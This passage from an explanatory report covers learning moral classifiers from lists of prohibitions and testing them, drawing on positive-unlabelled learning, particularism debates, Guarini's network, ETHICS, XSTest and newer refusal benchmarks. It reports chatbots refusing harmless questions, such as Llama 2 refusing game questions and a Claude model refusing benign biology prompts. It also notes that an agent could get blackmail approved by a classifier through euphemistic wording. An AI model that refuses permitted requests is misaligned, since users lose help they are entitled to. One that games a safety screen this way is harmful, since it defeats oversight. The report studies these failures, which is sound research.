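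*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) offers a way to correct for this. Elkan and Noto had a database of more than 4,000 proteins that carry signals across cell membranes, and wanted a classifier to find others that belonged in it. Nobody had compiled a list of proteins that don't belong. A biologist asked for examples could only answer "all other proteins", and some of those were the ones the classifier was meant to find. The developer of a moral classifier who has only prohibitions is in much the same position.

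In their terms, the listed examples are "positive" and the rest are "unlabelled". For a list of prohibitions, "positive" therefore means forbidden. The method starts by training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an action is on the list, which is a question the data can answer. Let g(x) be the probability it gives for action x, and let c be the share of all forbidden actions that the list contains. If every forbidden action had the same chance of being listed, then

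probability that x is forbidden = g(x) / c

An action gets onto the list only if it is forbidden and then picked. The probability that an action is listed is therefore the probability that it is forbidden multiplied by c, the probability that a forbidden action is picked. Dividing the probability of being listed by c gives the probability that the action is forbidden.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 actions are forbidden, and the list contains 60 of those 300, so c is 0.2. The classifier can tell three groups of actions apart, but not the actions within a group.

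| Group | Actions | Forbidden | On the list | g | g / c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 200 | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Borrowing without asking | 200 | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Everyday kindnesses | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5 on g, the classifier would permit all 200 frauds, because only a fifth of them are listed. The correction raises their probability to 1. Lowering the threshold on g from 0.5 to 0.5c, which is 0.1 here, leads to the same decisions. The correction doesn't change the order of the actions, so a developer who only wants to rank them by how suspect they are can use g as it is.

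Elkan and Noto also describe a second method, which trains a new classifier on two copies of each unlisted action. One copy has the label "forbidden" and counts with weight

w = ((1 − c) / c) × (g / (1 − g))

Each unlisted action is counted as two copies, one labeled "forbidden" with weight w and the other labeled "permitted" with weight 1 − w. For an unlisted case of borrowing, w is 4 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.44, which matches the true share of forbidden cases, 80 out of 180. Adding the values of w for all the unlisted actions to the 60 listed ones gives 60 + 160 + 80 = 300, the true number of forbidden actions.

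### Estimating how complete the list is

In practice nobody knows c, so Elkan and Noto recommend estimating it by averaging g over listed examples held back from training. They tested this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points in two dimensions, with a fifth of the positive points labelled. Using only 20 labelled points, they estimated c at 0.1928; the true value was 0.2.

The average equals c only if an example's description leaves no doubt about its status. Borrowing without asking doesn't meet this condition, because half of the cases are forbidden and the classifier can't tell which. The average over the 60 listed actions is (40 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1) / 60, or about 0.167. Dividing by 0.167 gives borrowing a probability of 0.6, so the classifier would forbid all of it. It also gives fraud a probability of 1.2, which is impossible. Short descriptions often leave this kind of doubt, as "help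 a thief" does, so a developer who uses this estimate will tend to make the classifier too strict.

The calculation of how many actions are forbidden also depends on where the unlabelled actions come from. It works if someone draws one sample and then labels some of the forbidden actions in it, but developers are more likely to write the prohibitions separately and add ordinary actions from the web. Elkan and Noto point out that the overall share of positive examples can't be determined from data collected this way. The protein records were also collected separately, with 2,453 from the specialized database and 4,906 from a general one. Experts who checked the second group by hand found that 348 of its records, about 7%, belonged with the first. Both of Elkan and Noto's methods did better on these records than the best earlier method, so the correction can be useful even when the data don't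 fit the theory exactly.

### Lists that leave out the less obvious wrongs

The assumption that every forbidden action was equally likely to be listed fits moral lists poorly, because writers think of murder before they think of backdating an invoice. Suppose half of 100 violent acts are on the list but only 10 of 200 frauds. The list still contains 60 of 300 forbidden actions, so c is still 0.2. For fraud, g is now 0.05, and the correction raises it only to 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the classifier permits every fraud.

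Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the equal-chance assumption very strong and propose a weaker one that lets the chance of being labelled vary with an example's features. The developer then divides g by the chance of being labelled for each kind of action, called its propensity score. For fraud the score is 0.05, and 0.05 / 0.05 gives the correct probability of 1. But someone has to estimate how likely the writers were to think of each kind of wrong, and the list is weak evidence of that. If it contains few frauds, the writers may have overlooked fraud or may have considered most sharp dealing acceptable. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, a 2025 paper, reports that existing methods for biased lists either need the propensity scores or make overly restrictive assumptions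 about how examples came to be labelled.

A developer working with moral lists can often avoid the problem by paying annotators to label a few hundred of the unlisted actions. Elkan and Noto's correction is more useful where labels are hard to get, such as for a historical code whose writers are dead.

### The ratio of forbidden to permitted entries

A list with both kinds of label still has an effect on unlisted actions, through the ratio between them. Suppose half of the entries are forbidden but only 1 in 100 of the actions that the classifier will meet in use is. The classifier gives an action a 0.9 probability of being forbidden, which is odds of 9 to 1. To adjust for the difference, multiply the odds by the real ratio of forbidden to permitted actions and divide by the ratio on the list:

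9 × (1/99) / (1/1) = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of about 8%, so the action is probably permitted. To forbid only actions more likely than not to be forbidden, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99.

The ratio of forbidden to permitted entries can also act as a closure rule that nobody chose. When an action's vector gives the classifier no useful information, the weighted sum is close to zero and the bias determines the verdict. If a classifier can learn only from the counts, a list with 80 forbidden entries and 20 permitted ones gives it a bias of ln(80/20), or 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8 that the action is forbidden. With 20 forbidden entries and 80 permitted ones, the probability is 0.2. The first list leads to something like residual prohibition and the second to something like natural liberty. Gaus and Nichols found the reverse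 in people. Real classifiers are less predictable than this, because an unusual phrase can have a vector that produces a confident verdict in either direction.

Adding permitted neighbours for each prohibition, such as classroom chemistry beside nerve gas, helps with actions near the boundary but not with actions unlike anything on the list. For those, the developer has to decide which mistake is worse. If permitting a forbidden action costs M and blocking a permitted one costs B, the threshold that minimizes the expected cost is

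B / (B + M)

If wrongly permitting an action is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking one, the classifier should block any action with more than a 0.1 probability of being one that should be forbidden. That threshold might suit an agent with access to a bank account, but it would make a recipe assistant frustrating to use. An agent can also ask a person about an unfamiliar action instead of permitting or blocking it, as long as the classifier can recognize that the action is unfamiliar.

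### Whether right actions share a pattern

All these corrections assume that unlisted wrongs resemble listed ones in a way that a program can detect. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. Moral generalists think morality is best understood through principles, such as "keep your promises". Moral particularists deny this, and hold that what matters in one case may not matter in another, or may matter in the opposite way.

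*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) argues against particularism by pointing to how our verdict on an action changes as its description is filled in. We judge an action wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, right when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out others' argument that right actions must share a pattern, even if it's too complicated for anyone to state. People meet only a finite number of examples of right and wrong actions, but can apply the words to new ones. If right actions had nothing in common that could be described without moral words, the examples would give people no basis for judging new actions.

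The pattern needn't be a single feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no one thing in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson and his co-authors reply that games still share the property of having feature A or feature B or feature C. Tsu warns that joining features with "or" can make the shared property trivial, since the things in any collection share the property of being one of those things. A classifier that has only memorized its list has learned a trivial pattern of this kind, which doesn't help it judge a new action. The argument needs a pattern that also covers unlisted cases.

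They add that moral words apply to actions because of what the actions are like, so if two actions are alike in every other respect, one can't be right and the other wrong. They find it incredible that we could use the word "right" consistently if right actions had nothing in common.

### Particularist replies

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds that the same consideration can count in favour of one action and against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is often a reason to make the remark, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and a stronger reason than usual if everyone is too gloomy. Generalists answer that this variation could itself follow more complicated rules, such as "funny remarks are good unless they are offensive". A classifier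 could learn such a rule from enough examples.

Dancy answers the argument about learning with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes, the typical examples of a concept. People recognize a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. A child could learn "wrong" in the same way, from typical wrongs such as hitting and stealing, without learning anything that all wrong actions have in common. Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles.

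Tsu adds two more alternatives. The first is John Horty's default reasoning, which treats "birds fly" as a rule that holds until something defeats it, so we expect a bird called Tweety to fly until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. For the second, Tsu follows John McDowell and suggests that the pattern may lie in how a community responds to actions, not in the actions themselves. In Tsu's example, an elderly man in colourful costume dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, but a foreigner could watch the dance many times, notice everything the performances have in common and still not understand why "piety" applies to them.

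These replies show that the ability to judge new cases doesn't prove that all right actions share a feature. They are weaker objections to the idea that a program can learn to predict moral verdicts. A program can compare new actions with prototypes, and it can learn defaults with exceptions. If the pattern lies in a community's responses, a program can still learn it from that community's labels. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi distinguishes helping a friend from helping a friend spread fake news. This is evidence that people's verdicts have some learnable regularity, but it doesn't show which kind. Unusual cases would help show this, because a classifier that relies on prototypes should do worst on actions that are atypical of their kind, such as a fraud carried out with great courtesy.

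Some philosophers sympathetic to particularism accept principles that include their own closure rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Holton's proposal that "lying is wrong" means "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong". "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle overrides this one. The ETHICS annotators worked under a similar assumption, that each description contained everything relevant.

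### Guarini's network

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion about neural networks in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes the experiment. Guarini trained a small network on 22 cases in which one person kills another or allows them to die, such as "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" (permissible) and "Jack kills Jill; Jack makes lots of money" (not permissible). The network then classified about 38 further cases relatively well.

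The network's errors depended on what the training cases left out. It could become biased against one sex unless the list contained matching cases with Jack and Jill in each role. If Jack commits most of the impermissible killings on a list, "Jack" predicts the label just as "kills" does, and nothing in the training shows which of them matters morally. The network then learns something close to a rule about men, which whoever wrote the list would never have included.

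In later experiments, Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. The network receives a case one phrase at a time. Vectors represent Jack, Jill, killing, allowing to die, six motives and eight consequences. After each phrase, the network copies the values of its 24 internal units into a memory, which it uses when it processes the next phrase. The target is 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones. Training worked much better when Guarini gave the network a target for each partial case, such as "Jill kills Jack" before the motive, as well as for the complete case.

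Guarini used the network to compare three ideas of what a moral rule is. A total standard has no exceptions, so if "killing is wrong" is one, killing in self-defence is wrong. Under a contributory standard, killing always counts against an action, but other considerations, such as self-defence, may outweigh it. The strongest form of holism treats killing in self-defence as an indivisible whole, in which killing makes no separate contribution.

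The test involved killing someone to free oneself from an imposed burden. Guarini took the example from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion, in which a person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if disconnected. Guarini labelled killing for this purpose impermissible and allowing someone to die for it permissible. The network learned each verdict from four training cases and applied it correctly to all 33 test cases of each kind. Guarini then replaced the action in one of the cases with a vector the network had never received. The last column adds up invented scores of −3 for killing, −1 for allowing to die and +2 for freedom from the burden.

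| Case | Network's verdict | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, with no motive or consequence | Impermissible | −3 |
| Unknown action, freedom from a burden | Permissible | +2 |
| Killing, freedom from a burden | Impermissible | −1 |
| Allowing to die, freedom from a burden | Permissible | +1 |

Separate contributions explain all four verdicts, and the network's internal values fit this explanation. Guarini applied principal component analysis to these values and found that killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end of the first component, while self-defence and freedom from a burden moved it the other way. On a distance measure that accounts for the spread of each group, killing for freedom was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini's explanation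 is that freedom outweighs killing in the network's internal layer but is outweighed by it in the output layer, although neither factor changes direction between the layers.

Guarini concludes that contributory standards describe the network better than indivisible wholes do. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he used similar networks and questioned whether they support Dancy's particularism at all. A network can learn without anyone giving it a moral principle and still end up with weights that work like principles. He places his view between particularism and exceptionless rules. One feature can strengthen or weaken another, as when planning makes a bank robber's killing worse but helps a defending army keep its killing within the laws of war.

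This is weak evidence about morality, though it is good evidence about one network. Guarini chose the motives and consequences in advance, so the network never had to discover which features of a situation matter. A consideration outside those 14, such as whether the victim consented, can't affect its verdict. He also supplied the labels, and a network trained on labels that follow from adding up considerations will tend to add them up too. In Dancy's best cases, a feature that counts for one action counts against another, as humour does in an offensive remark. A network with an internal layer could learn those cases too if the list contained them.

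Guarini's main concern in 2006 was that the network couldn't reclassify cases, which means changing a verdict after thinking again. Thomson asks readers who would permit disconnecting the violinist to notice a similarity with abortion after rape, and some of them change their minds. According to Wallach, the network couldn't extract a principle from its cases or give a reason for a verdict, so it had no principle or reason to revise. Guarini suggests that a separate reasoning process could use the similarities in the network's internal values. For an unlisted action, such a process might retrieve the closest listed cases and check whether the differences matter.

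### Deriving categories from ancient taboo lists

Another way to extend a list is to work out the general categories behind its entries and apply them to new actions. Feder (2025), in *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists*, had AI models identify such categories in lists of behaviour that people believed would bring divine punishment. The lists came from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel and from more recent studies of traditional societies. Feder doubted that existing theories of moral psychology, which aim to identify universal concerns, cover everything that matters to people in non-Western societies. Deriving categories from the lists themselves might reveal concerns that those theories miss.

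Feder then had human respondents and other AI models compare the new categories with the existing frameworks. The new categories did well enough for Feder to conclude that this approach to studying morality is viable, and that AI models can create and use moral categories about as competently as people.

The success with human respondents suggests that the categories are clear enough for other people to use. But because the respondents are modern, it can't show that the lists' original writers would have recognized the categories. Agreement from other AI models adds less evidence, because models trained on similar modern text may share a modern interpretation of an ancient rule.

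The choice of category determines which unlisted actions a prohibition covers. Suppose a list forbids taking bread from a temple. If the category is theft, the prohibition also covers taking a neighbour's bread but not eating your own bread in the temple. If the category is defiling a sacred place, the reverse is true. Other entries can help decide between the two. A ban on moving a neighbour's boundary stone would suggest the category is theft, and a ban on entering the temple unwashed would suggest it is defilement. If the list contains both bans, its writers probably cared about both theft and defilement, so the classifier can't safely treat either unlisted action as permitted.

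## Using lists of actions as test sets

Comparing a classifier's verdicts with the labels on a test set is quick, but it takes more care to make sure that the withheld actions are new to the classifier and that it cannot classify them correctly for the wrong reasons.

### Holding actions out

Near-duplicates can make a test much too easy. The Norm Bank contains each action from *Moral Stories* in six forms, such as a statement and a question. If a developer puts a random tenth of those entries in the test set, the chance that a test entry's other five forms are all there too is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Otherwise, the classifier has trained on at least one other form of the same action, with the same label. The developer can avoid this by splitting the stories into training and test sets before generating the six forms.

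Two annotators may also have independently written "steal a bike" and "steal a bicycle". A program can find such cases by computing the cosine similarity between every test action and every training action. Someone should read the matches before deleting them, because an automatic filter would throw out some of the most useful test items. For example, "help a friend" and "help a friend spread fake news" are similar but have opposite labels, so a classifier cannot get one right by copying the other's label.

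Sometimes the text of an item reveals its label. Hendrycks and colleagues took their long ETHICS scenarios from Reddit posts, which the posters can edit after people have voted. A poster might mention the verdict or apologize for the behaviour in an edit, so the researchers kept edited posts out of the test sets. They also balanced the labels, so a program that always answers "not wrong" scores about 50%.

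The size of the test limits how precise the score can be. If a classifier's true accuracy is a, its score on n random items has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a) / n)

The standard error of a 90% accuracy score is 3 percentage points with 100 test items and 0.6 points with 2,500. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so on 100 items, a score of 92% is little evidence that a classifier is better than one that scored 90%.

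### Scoring pairs

A contrast pair consists of two descriptions that differ by a few words but have opposite labels, such as "kill time" and "kill people". The pair score is the fraction of pairs in which the classifier labels both descriptions correctly. It exposes classifiers that respond only to the words the two descriptions share. For example, a classifier that permits everything labels half of the descriptions correctly but has a pair score of zero.

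Suppose a test has 100 pairs and a classifier labels 180 of the 200 descriptions correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. If its 20 errors fall in 20 different pairs, it gets 80 pairs entirely right. If they fall two to a pair, it gets 90 right. For groups of k descriptions and an accuracy of a, the group score (the share of groups with no errors) can be anywhere from 1 − k(1 − a), or zero if that is negative, up to a. If the errors are independent, it is about aᵏ.

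| Descriptions per group | Lowest group score at 90% accuracy | With independent errors | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |

The gap between accuracy and pair score can be much larger if only part of the test consists of pairs. Suppose 160 of the 200 descriptions are easy and unrelated, and the other 40 form 20 pairs. A classifier that gets all the easy ones right but gives the same verdict to both halves of every pair answers 180 correctly, so its accuracy is 90%, but its pair score is zero. If its 20 errors had instead been both halves of 10 pairs, its pair score would have been 50%.

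Pair scoring is also stricter than the ETHICS comparison in which the moral direction scored 84.16%. That comparison required only that the acceptable statement score higher than the other.

Three of the five ETHICS tasks use group scoring, in which a model gets credit only if it judges every statement in a group correctly. One of these tasks tests whether a model can judge which duties follow from a role. A teacher, for example, should give students feedback but should not let them cheat on tests. Random guessing succeeds on 6.3% of the groups in this task, the same as the chance of guessing four coin tosses correctly. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 64.1%, which corresponds to about 89% of single statements if errors are independent. GPT-3 got 3.4%, less than random guessing, probably because it tended to give similar statements the same answer, which fails when a group mixes reasonable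 and unreasonable ones.

### The hard test set in ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues also made a hard version of each test from the items on which two small language models had the highest loss. These are the average scores over the five tasks:

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0% | 47.9% | 23.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0% | 44.1% | 23.9 |
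| BERT-large | 56.1% | 27.7% | 28.4 |
| BERT-base | 51.6% | 24.0% | 27.6 |
| GPT-3, examples in the prompt | 36.8% | 31.1% | 5.7 |
| Random guessing | 24.2% | 24.2% | 0 |

Group scoring exaggerates these drops. ALBERT's score on the justice task, for example, fell from 59.9% to 38.2%. If errors were independent in groups of four, accuracy on single statements would have fallen from about 88% to 79%.

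The selection puts models like BERT at a disadvantage, so the hard test is more useful for comparing models unrelated to the two used to select its items.

All these models date from 2020 or earlier. Newer models such as GPT-4o correctly answer more than 90% of the commonsense items in *JETHICS*, the Japanese counterpart. When models score this high, mistakes in the labels may account for much of the remaining difference between their scores.

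### Small edits that reverse the label

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, made a different kind of hard test by editing entries from *Moral Stories*. Some of the edits change as few as three to five words but reverse the label. In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, and the edited version makes them candy cigarettes. Other edits should leave the label alone, so a good classifier would ignore them. Fitzgerald tested a version of RoBERTa trained on the original stories:

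| Edit | Should the label change? | Stories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| A detail of what happens | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |
| Wording that praises or condemns the action | No | 328 | 71.7% |
| A different social norm beside the story | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Names or genders | No | 324 | 100% |

The 51.6% means that the classifier changed its label in about half of the stories where it should have, not that it was guessing. A classifier that ignored every edit would keep giving the old labels and score close to zero. If this one was also 99.6% accurate on the originals of these stories, it labelled both versions correctly in between 51.2% and 51.6% of pairs, which is about half its accuracy on the ordinary test.

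The classifier did worst when the edit replaced an object, as with the cigarettes, getting 6 of 23 right. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the pattern makes sense. *Moral Stories* usually introduces the setting and the character's job early on, and Fitzgerald suggests that training taught the classifier to give these details more weight than an object mentioned in passing.

Part of the fall may come from the original test being too easy. The classifier received the consequences of each action as well as the action, and Fitzgerald notes that adding norms, context and consequences raises accuracy on *Moral Stories* from 84% to 99%. Writers often give bad actions bad outcomes, so a classifier can sometimes infer the label from the ending. If an edit changed the action but not the ending, the story contained evidence for both labels. Fitzgerald also wrote and labelled the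 edits alone. Some people would object to handing out candy cigarettes, and they would agree with the classifier's "mistake".

The results for loaded wording matter more for anyone who wants to screen an agent. Adding the words "behaves morally by" to a description of Sam shooting a man over a parking space can change the verdict. Accuracy was 77.1% on edits that stated a judgement outright and 59.4% on those that only implied one. Fitzgerald concedes that some of the implicit edits may also change the facts. For example, throwing away "clothes that could have gone to impoverished children" suggests that someone had a chance to donate them, while throwing away "children's clothes" does not. Still, an agent that writes the descriptions a classifier judges could get blackmail approved by describing it as helping a politician reconsider his policies.

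The perfect score on names and genders is good news, but a classifier that makes no mistakes on 324 random items could still have a true error rate as high as 0.9%.

### Harmless questions that sound harmful

Chatbots have the same problem with the word "kill" that moral classifiers do. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe contrasts, such as how to kill a person. The safe questions come in ten types, with 25 questions in each, including figures of speech, video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

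The researchers read every answer themselves and sorted it into compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might declare that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to do it. These are the results on the safe questions:

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
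| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text), Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games and sport, including one about killing someone in *Call of Duty*. Mistral 7B looks best in the table, but it also complied with even the most unsafe questions, and the contrasts are included to catch models that do this.

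Recent models score far higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores retrieved in November 2025, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99; GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4 scored 0.97; Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.96; and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.95. A difference of 0.01 is four or five of the 450 questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a page with results for 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

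A problem can persist after models saturate a test for it. According to *aiXamine* (2026), current models generally do well at answering harmless questions, but their scores still differ on OR-Bench, a harder collection. For example, OpenAI's open models with 120 and 20 billion weights had notably low OR-Bench scores despite strong results on the other tests.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts in 55 of 60 attempts (91.7%), but those attempts covered only 12 prompts, each repeated five times, so the figure is weak evidence about biology questions in general. Anthropic also deliberately restricts biology, so some of these refusals reflect policy rather than a misreading of the question. Still, a few hundred everyday questions would not have revealed them. Other models' refusals depended heavily on framing. Amazon Nova Pro refused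 0.6% of all prompts, benign or not, in their original form and 86.7% in one alternative framing.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) compared XSTest with a set of newly generated harmless questions. Model rankings on the two sets were largely unrelated, with a correlation of −0.163. When most models score close to 1, their order depends on a handful of questions, so a correlation near zero is unsurprising. Models refused an average of 16.3% of the new questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

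The same study found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.836. A developer can therefore improve one result while making the other worse, and should report them separately. If a test counts correct responses to all 450 XSTest questions, a model that refuses everything gets 44% and one that answers everything gets 56%, although the second is much more dangerous.

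### When failures guide training

XSTest also led to changes in some of the models it tested. Llama 2's makers dropped the system prompt after an early version of the paper and other criticism appeared. This is a good use of a test, but later scores are harder to interpret because the makers now know what the test measures.

The human-rights test by Jiang and colleagues has the same difficulty. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 statements about the rights of different groups, or about 105. Its errors were concentrated in a few areas:

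| Kind of identity | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status, such as poor or homeless people | 6.07% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% |
| Gender, sexual orientation | 0% |

Delphi+ disagreed with 0.7% of the statements, or about 57. Its additional training examples were questions from the public, not items from the test, so the improvement is some evidence that Delphi+ learned something that applies beyond those examples. The evidence would have been much weaker if the researchers had trained on the 105 failed statements, because Delphi+ could have memorized the answers or learned to answer yes to anything containing "have the right to".

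The test could not have detected that shortcut, because agreement is the correct answer to all 8,094 statements. A program that agreed with everything would get a perfect score, and would also agree that wealthy people have the right to own other people. Adding false statements like that one would turn the test into contrast pairs.

A developer who wants to learn from failures and still have a trustworthy test needs two sets of items. The developer uses the first to find and fix mistakes, and doesn't look at the second until the end. The second set should contain identities and rights that don't appear in the first, since otherwise the two sets would share most of their wording.

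Choosing between versions of a classifier by their test scores can inflate the reported score, even if no test item enters the training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the one that scores highest on a 500-item test. The standard error of each score is 1.3 percentage points, and the best of 20 such scores is typically about 1.9 standard errors above the average. The chosen version will therefore score around 92.5%, although it is no more accurate than the others.

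### Other ways to get a misleading score

A language model may have met a public test such as ETHICS during its general training. If a model has memorized the answers to a share m of the items and has an accuracy of a on the others, its score is

m + (1 − m)a

If a model has memorized half of the test items and gets 80% of the rest right, it scores 90%. Its developers can check for memorization by writing new items in the same style and seeing whether the score falls. Overlap between training and test items is sometimes easier to find, as with the ETHICS scenarios in Delphi's training data.

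If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, a classifier that judges every action correctly scores only 95%, and one that scores 99% must have reproduced most of the wrong labels. Very high scores on moral lists are therefore suspicious. On the ETHICS commonsense test, RoBERTa-large scored 90.4%, only 3.5 points below the Indian workers' 93.9%, so reducing its remaining errors would not necessarily make it a better judge.

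Some labels are debatable but not plainly wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) says most of the likely disagreement over XSTest concerns safe but sensitive questions, especially about privacy, and attributes it more to the judges than to the labels. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. Answering does no harm, but a company might reasonably prefer a model that never gets into the habit of giving out such numbers.

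The choice of items can also favour the method under test. The Moral Choice Machine's 0.73 correlation, for example, excludes the verbs in the middle of the scale, where two embeddings would be most likely to disagree. A list drawn from one embedding can show that a second agrees with it, but showing that either is right requires human verdicts on independently chosen actions.

Using a language model to write the test creates a milder version of the same problem. Röttger and colleagues had some help from GPT-4 in finding words with double meanings and figures of speech for XSTest, and GPT-4 then refused none of the questions of either type. It might have refused none anyway, since Mistral 7B refused almost none, but a model is unlikely to suggest double meanings that it doesn't know.

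### Tests with one right answer

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 66 of them (96%), the test is a fixed set of cases. In 52 (75%), the researchers compare the model's verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of crowdworkers. Other measures are less common:

| What the researchers examine | Papers |
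|---|---|
| Verdicts on cases | 68 |
| Whether verdicts are consistent across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| The quality of the model's reasoning | 27 |
| Whether the model can adopt a different moral outlook on request | 13 |
| Whether a verdict falls within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Whether the model recognizes that it needs more information | 3 |

Snoswell and colleagues object to reference answers because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Collecting more opinions doesn't solve this, since someone still has to combine them, and the result may be inconsistent. Suppose three people consider whether Ann wrongly broke a promise, and they agree that she acted wrongly only if the promise was binding and she had no good excuse.

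| | Was the promise binding? | Did she lack an excuse? | Did she act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but most say the promise was binding, most say Ann had no excuse, and most say she did nothing wrong. A test that used these majority answers as labels would penalize any model that correctly concluded from the first two that Ann did something wrong.

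Snoswell and colleagues would judge a model by four criteria instead of a single right answer. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They found no paper that checked whether a model's stated reasons actually produced its verdict. The norms that ClarityEthic writes beside its verdicts would fail such a check, because its scoring model never receives them.

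This proposal would change verdict tests more than replace them. Someone still has to decide which verdicts are out of range, and a list of clear cases is a natural way to record those decisions. Snoswell and colleagues exempt extreme cases from their objection. The objection is strongest against lists that give a contested action a single label, and much weaker against lists of clear wrongs, such as poisoning a well.

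### Relevant facts buried in detail

Almost all the cases in the survey also come with the morally important facts already picked out. Whoever wrote "Help a friend spread fake news" had already left out irrelevant details, such as what the friend was wearing, and identified the news as fake. Snoswell and colleagues call this "moral packaging" and compare it to doing 99% of the work for the model. An agent that reads a company's emails has to pick out the morally important facts itself.

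In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how much this help matters. They gave six language models 12 short scenarios from published research, including *Moral Stories*, and asked each model to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain them, reach a conclusion and say what else it would want to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. A separate group of 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without checking the verdicts against an answer key.

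The researchers summarized these comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each participant a strength β. The probability that assessors prefer answer i to answer j is

1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

They set β to zero for the human answers. GPT-4o's β for identifying relevant features was 0.33, so assessors should prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

For a second experiment, the researchers took unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language, and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. The table converts the published β values into the same percentages where the difference from the human answers was statistically significant.

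| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models were better than the public at picking out relevant features in the tidy scenarios. In the new scenarios, no model did better than the public, and three did worse. Once the models had listed some features, they were about as good as people at explaining them and drawing conclusions.

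The effects are modest. Even with the largest, the model's answer was still preferred about two times in five. The new scenarios were also both messier and absent from the models' training data, so memorization could explain part of the models' earlier advantage. GPT-4o rewrote the new scenarios before being tested on them, which may have helped it avoid the drop seen in Claude's results. The human answers had an advantage in both experiments, because the researchers chose the best of several for each scenario but used each model's first answer.

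Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and assessors rated their answers no higher than the public's. Perhaps expertise doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the assessors couldn't recognize it, in which case their ratings are also a poor measure of the models' skill.

The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do, but the design is still useful. A developer could hide each forbidden action on a list in a page of ordinary activity, then compare the classifier's accuracy on those pages with its accuracy on the bare list. A large gap would mean that the classifier relies on someone else to pick out the relevant actions.

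### What verdict tests do well

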